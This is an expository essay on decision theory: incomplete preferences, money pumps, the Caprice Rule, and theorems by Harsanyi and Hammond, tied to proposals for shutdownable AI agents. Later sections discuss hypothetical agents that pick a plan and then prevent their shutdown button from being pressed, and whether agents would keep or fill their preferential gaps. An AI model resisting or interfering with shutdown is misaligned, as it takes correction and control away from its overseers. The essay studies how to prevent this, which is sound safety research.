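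A commenter used a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to narrow down which utility function the committee would end up with. If the committee's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and it is indifferent whenever both members are, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. With the utilities above, anchovy ranks below mushroom if Lorell's weight is less than half of Wentworth's, and above pepperoni if Lorell's weight is more than twice Wentworth's. Between those ratios, the committee ranks pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third.

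If nobody ever offers pepperoni for anchovy, dropping the vetoes can't help both members, and Wentworth accepts that an agent would then be indifferent between keeping its gaps and filling them. For both to gain, the members must also roughly agree on which offers are likely, and they must gain more from the deal than they lose by it. One commenter doubted that real committees would always reach such deals, and cited the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that a buyer and a seller with private information can't always complete worthwhile trades. This worry applies less to a single agent, which can commit itself without bargaining.

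### Turning the egg into the egg and a dollar

A commenter gave a simpler version of the argument using the sweetening pump. In this case, an agent can keep the Fabergé egg (A) or move on to a choice between the wedding album (B) and the egg with a dollar (A+). Suppose the agent moves on with probability $q$ and then takes A+ with probability $p$. It could instead commit to always moving on and then taking the album just often enough to keep its overall chance of getting the album the same.

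| Result | Without the commitment | With it | Without it, if p = q = 1/2 | With it, if p = q = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | $q(1-p)$ | $q(1-p)$ | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A+ | $qp$ | $1-q(1-p)$ | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| A | $1-q$ | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

The commitment turns every chance of the egg alone into a chance of the egg with a dollar. This is an improvement however the agent might rank eggs and albums, and it is worth $1-q$ dollars on average. With $p = q = 1/2$, an agent that values small sums linearly would pay up to 50 cents for the commitment. The commenter thought someone could therefore charge the agent for completing its own preferences.

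The chance of the album must stay fixed. In his first attempt, the commenter changed only the first choice, so that the agent always moved on and then tossed a coin as before. This raises the chances of both A+ and the album to 1/2, and an agent with a gap between eggs and albums need not prefer that.

The commenter later realised he had misread the Caprice Rule. An agent that follows the rule never keeps A when it could have A+, so $q$ is already 1. The commitment then changes nothing, and the agent has no reason to pay for it. He still thought the argument worked against an agent that sometimes keeps A.

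### A designer who sees further than the agent

Wentworth's main objection to the Caprice Rule was that the agent has to know which trades it will get. Thornley replied that the agent can follow the rule if it can foresee the offer of A+, and that otherwise it never learns what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. He compared such an agent to someone who doesn't buy a lottery ticket that, unknown to them, would have won.

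This is a good reply about the agent's own reasons, but a designer might notice the loss even if the agent doesn't. In Wentworth and Lorell's argument, the agent needs foresight only when it makes the deal, and a designer, evolution or the training of a neural network could supply that foresight.

Thornley grants that a designer might gain by filling an agent's gaps, but only under some forecasts. If the agent is equally likely to face the sweetening pump or its mirror image, in which the album gets the extra dollar, filling the gap doesn't reduce the agent's chance of a dominated result. If the sweetening pump has a probability of 0.6 and its mirror image 0.4, the designer can reduce that chance from 0.5 to 0.4 by making the agent always choose the album. To reduce it further, the designer would have to give the agent foresight, and an agent with foresight can follow the Caprice Rule.

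Thornley adds that a designer shouldn't always try to make dominated results as rare as possible. Suppose a maximiser without foresight has to choose between items worth 10 and 0. With probability 0.6, taking the worse item leads to a later offer worth 11, and otherwise it leads to nothing. Always taking the worse item gives a dominated result only 40% of the time, but its average value is 6.6, while always taking the better one gives 10. The better policy in this case depends on how much utility the agent loses when it gets a dominated result.

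### Can an observer tell the difference?

After giving up his money pump, the commenter argued that an agent following the Caprice Rule is "behaviorally indistinguishable from an agent with complete preferences". On his reading, the agent picks an unbeaten plan at random and carries it out. For any single run of choices, an observer who knows the agent's beliefs can find a utility function that would have produced the same run.

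Thornley offered a counterexample in which an agent swaps the egg for the album, swaps back, and then refuses to swap the egg for the album and a dollar. The commenter replied, correctly for this sequence of swaps, that a maximiser that likes the egg best could do the same, since nothing requires it to take the shortest route.

Separate choices are a different matter. Suppose an observer gives the agent each of these choices many times, on its own:

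- Between A and A+, the agent always takes A+.
- Between A and B, it takes each about half the time.
- Between A+ and B, it also takes each about half the time.

A maximiser that picks at random only when utilities tie can't do this, because B can't tie with both A and A+. The commenter's claim therefore holds for a single run but not for patterns across separate choices, which are needed to predict what the agent will do next time.

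A related disagreement arose in 2026 over Peter Hammond's theorem of 1988. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, posted a summary of Hammond's paper, which the language model Claude had written and Hammond had approved. Hammond considers a rule that picks out one or more acceptable options at every point of a decision tree, and his first three premises are:

- Only consequences matter, so if two trees offer the same consequences, the acceptable choices lead to the same ones in both.
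- What is acceptable at a point in the tree doesn't depend on how the agent got there.
- The rule covers every finite tree.

These premises imply that the agent's behaviour fits a preference ranking. With a further premise about continuity, it maximises expected utility.

In the replies to *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, a commenter objected that the theorem concerns only how we can represent behaviour, and asked whether people should have complete preferences when they deliberate. Grilo agreed that the theorem doesn't settle this, and posted an explanation by Claude. If the rule accepts both of two options, the theorem treats them as equally good, but an agent that found them incomparable and picked arbitrarily would behave the same way.

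That is true of two options on their own, but an earlier option can distinguish the cases. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule may take either A or B if it has no other options, but may not take A if it has already turned down A+. It therefore violates Hammond's second premise, so his theorem doesn't apply to it. An agent that satisfies all three premises may still regard the egg and the album as incomparable while it deliberates, but its choices can't follow the pattern in the list above.

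### Why the dispute is about artificial agents

Steve Omohundro, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky expected capable AI agents to become expected utility maximisers. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) argues that an AI would have reason to care about expected utility because agents with incoherent preferences waste things they value. If this is right, capable agents have a reason to become coherent whatever their goals, and people can predict something about them before building them.

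Thornley hopes that this prediction is wrong, because he wants to use preferential gaps to build agents that don't resist shutdown. Indifference wouldn't be enough. Suppose an agent collects coins and is indifferent between shutting down with ten coins at noon and with ten in the evening. If it then expects to have eleven by evening, it will prefer the evening and would pay some fraction of a coin to prevent a noon shutdown. An agent with a preferential gap between the two shutdown times can refuse to pay whether it expects ten coins by evening or eleven.

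Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events in which they shut down at the same time. He argues that, under some further conditions, such an agent would maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each shutdown time is. It could still be useful, because it would prefer more coins to fewer for any given shutdown time. But if capable agents tend to fill their gaps, the effects of this training might not last.

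### Trammelling

An agent might lose its gaps through trammelling, in which each choice it makes limits what the Caprice Rule lets it do later. A reply to Thornley suggested that the rule gradually completes the agent's preferences, adding a new one whenever the agent has to decide. Thornley partly agreed, but said that the preferences would become complete only after the agent had faced a wide enough range of choices, which might take a very long time or never happen.

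Petersen argues that this worry is mostly mistaken when the agent knows its decision tree. If the agent can take A+ or move on to a choice between A and B, it must take B once it has moved on. But only A+ and B were acceptable from the start, so the agent's range of acceptable results hasn't shrunk. Petersen likens the agent to a hungry, thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, an observer can tell which it will reach, but it was free to pick either.

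Wentworth objected that this defines the problem away. On his reading, the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so all the trammelling happens at once. An agent with a shutdown button might at first find two plans acceptable, one in which someone presses the button and one in which nobody does, but pick the second and then prevent anyone from pressing it.

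Petersen agreed that having several acceptable plans isn't enough to make an agent accept shutdown. In Thornley's proposal, the gaps are meant to ensure that the agent doesn't mind moving probability between different shutdown times, and other conditions are meant to keep it from interfering with the button. Wentworth then restated his question in terms of behaviour, asking whether a capable agent in a rich environment will keep turning down chances to get the button pressed, and chances to prevent that, when taking them would require a sacrifice. Petersen thought the results on trammelling gave some reason for optimism, but he hadn't yet worked out how an agent that met all of Thornley's conditions would behave.

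Another commenter took the point further with the sweetening pump. Suppose nobody has pressed the button in A and A+, but someone has in B. If the agent can reach A+ only through B, an agent that never gives up A for B ends up with A, which is dominated by A+. To avoid this, the agent has to move on from A, which affects whether the button gets pressed. Petersen replied that the agent may still end up with either A+ or B and has no reason to favour one over the other.

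This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because the Caprice Rule still requires the agent to leave A. A rule that only requires an agent to avoid dominated strategies will sometimes require it to cross a gap. Thornley's other conditions would have to prevent this wherever crossing the gap means interfering with the button.

### Would an agent protect its gaps?

Agents usually have a reason to protect their strict preferences. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* gives the example of an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. The agent won't change itself to want something else, because that would lead to fewer paperclips.

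Thornley concedes that this reasoning doesn't protect gaps. If an agent with a gap between the egg and the album comes to prefer the egg, it will choose the egg, and its present self has no objection. He calls this "a serious limitation" of his proposal. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *Reflective stability* about satisficers, agents that accept anything good enough. A satisficer would approve of building another satisficer, but it might also approve of building a maximiser, since the result would probably be good enough.

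Thornley mentions two possible solutions. The first is Timothy L. Williamson's argument that filling one gap will often lead an agent to make other choices that look bad to it now. Thornley wasn't convinced by a short version of the argument and hadn't yet read the long one. The argument can't apply to every way of filling gaps. Suppose an agent with a set of utility functions switches to maximising a weighted average of them, with every weight positive. If the agent had, before the switch, strictly preferred some available plan to the one it now picks, that plan would also have a higher average, so the agent would have picked it. The second solution is to train the agent to value its present pattern of preferences for its own sake, but Thornley wouldn't want to rely on this.

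One recent theorem seems to show that agents must either fill their gaps or be unstable. In *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, a leader must appoint a successor to face some unknown choice. The leader's choices may depend only on the list of lotteries available. The leader is stable if, whenever one candidate would act exactly as the leader would, the leader appoints that candidate or another who would give each outcome the same chance. According to the theorem, the only stable leaders are expected utility maximisers who break every tie using further utility functions.

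We can see how the proof works by considering a leader who tosses a coin to choose between eggs and albums. The successor will work on either Monday or Tuesday, with equal probability.

| | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Eggs and albums available on both days | Tosses a coin on either day: egg with probability 1/2 | Tosses a coin on Monday, takes the album on Tuesday: egg with probability 1/4 |
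| Only albums available on Tuesday | Takes the egg on Monday: egg with probability 1/2 | Tosses a coin on Monday: egg with probability 1/4 |

In both rows, the leader chooses between a 1/2 and a 1/4 chance of an egg. The candidate who acts like the leader is the first in one row and the second in the other. A leader who looks only at the lotteries must choose the same way in both rows, so fails to match that candidate in at least one row.

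But this test is very demanding. A maximiser that gives the egg and the album equal utility and tosses a coin fails it in the same way, although nobody would call its preferences defective. The theorem also does not apply to an agent that follows the Caprice Rule, because the agent's choices can depend on options it has given up. The theorem therefore gives an agent with gaps little reason to fill them unless it already wants successors that act exactly as it does.

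The effort of filling gaps may matter more. The commenter who proposed the money pump pointed out that any agent with finite precision has slightly incomplete preferences. He thought that a more precise version of himself would do better by his own standards, but that the losses were usually too small to justify the effort of working out the missing preferences. Thornley replied that some agents may have gaps for which there is no correct answer to work out.

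For an agent that already avoids dominated strategies, even a small cost could determine whether it should fill its gaps. If filling them gains it nothing and costs ten cents, it should leave them alone. But the Caprice Rule requires memory, and if that memory costs more than ten cents, the agent should fill its gaps.
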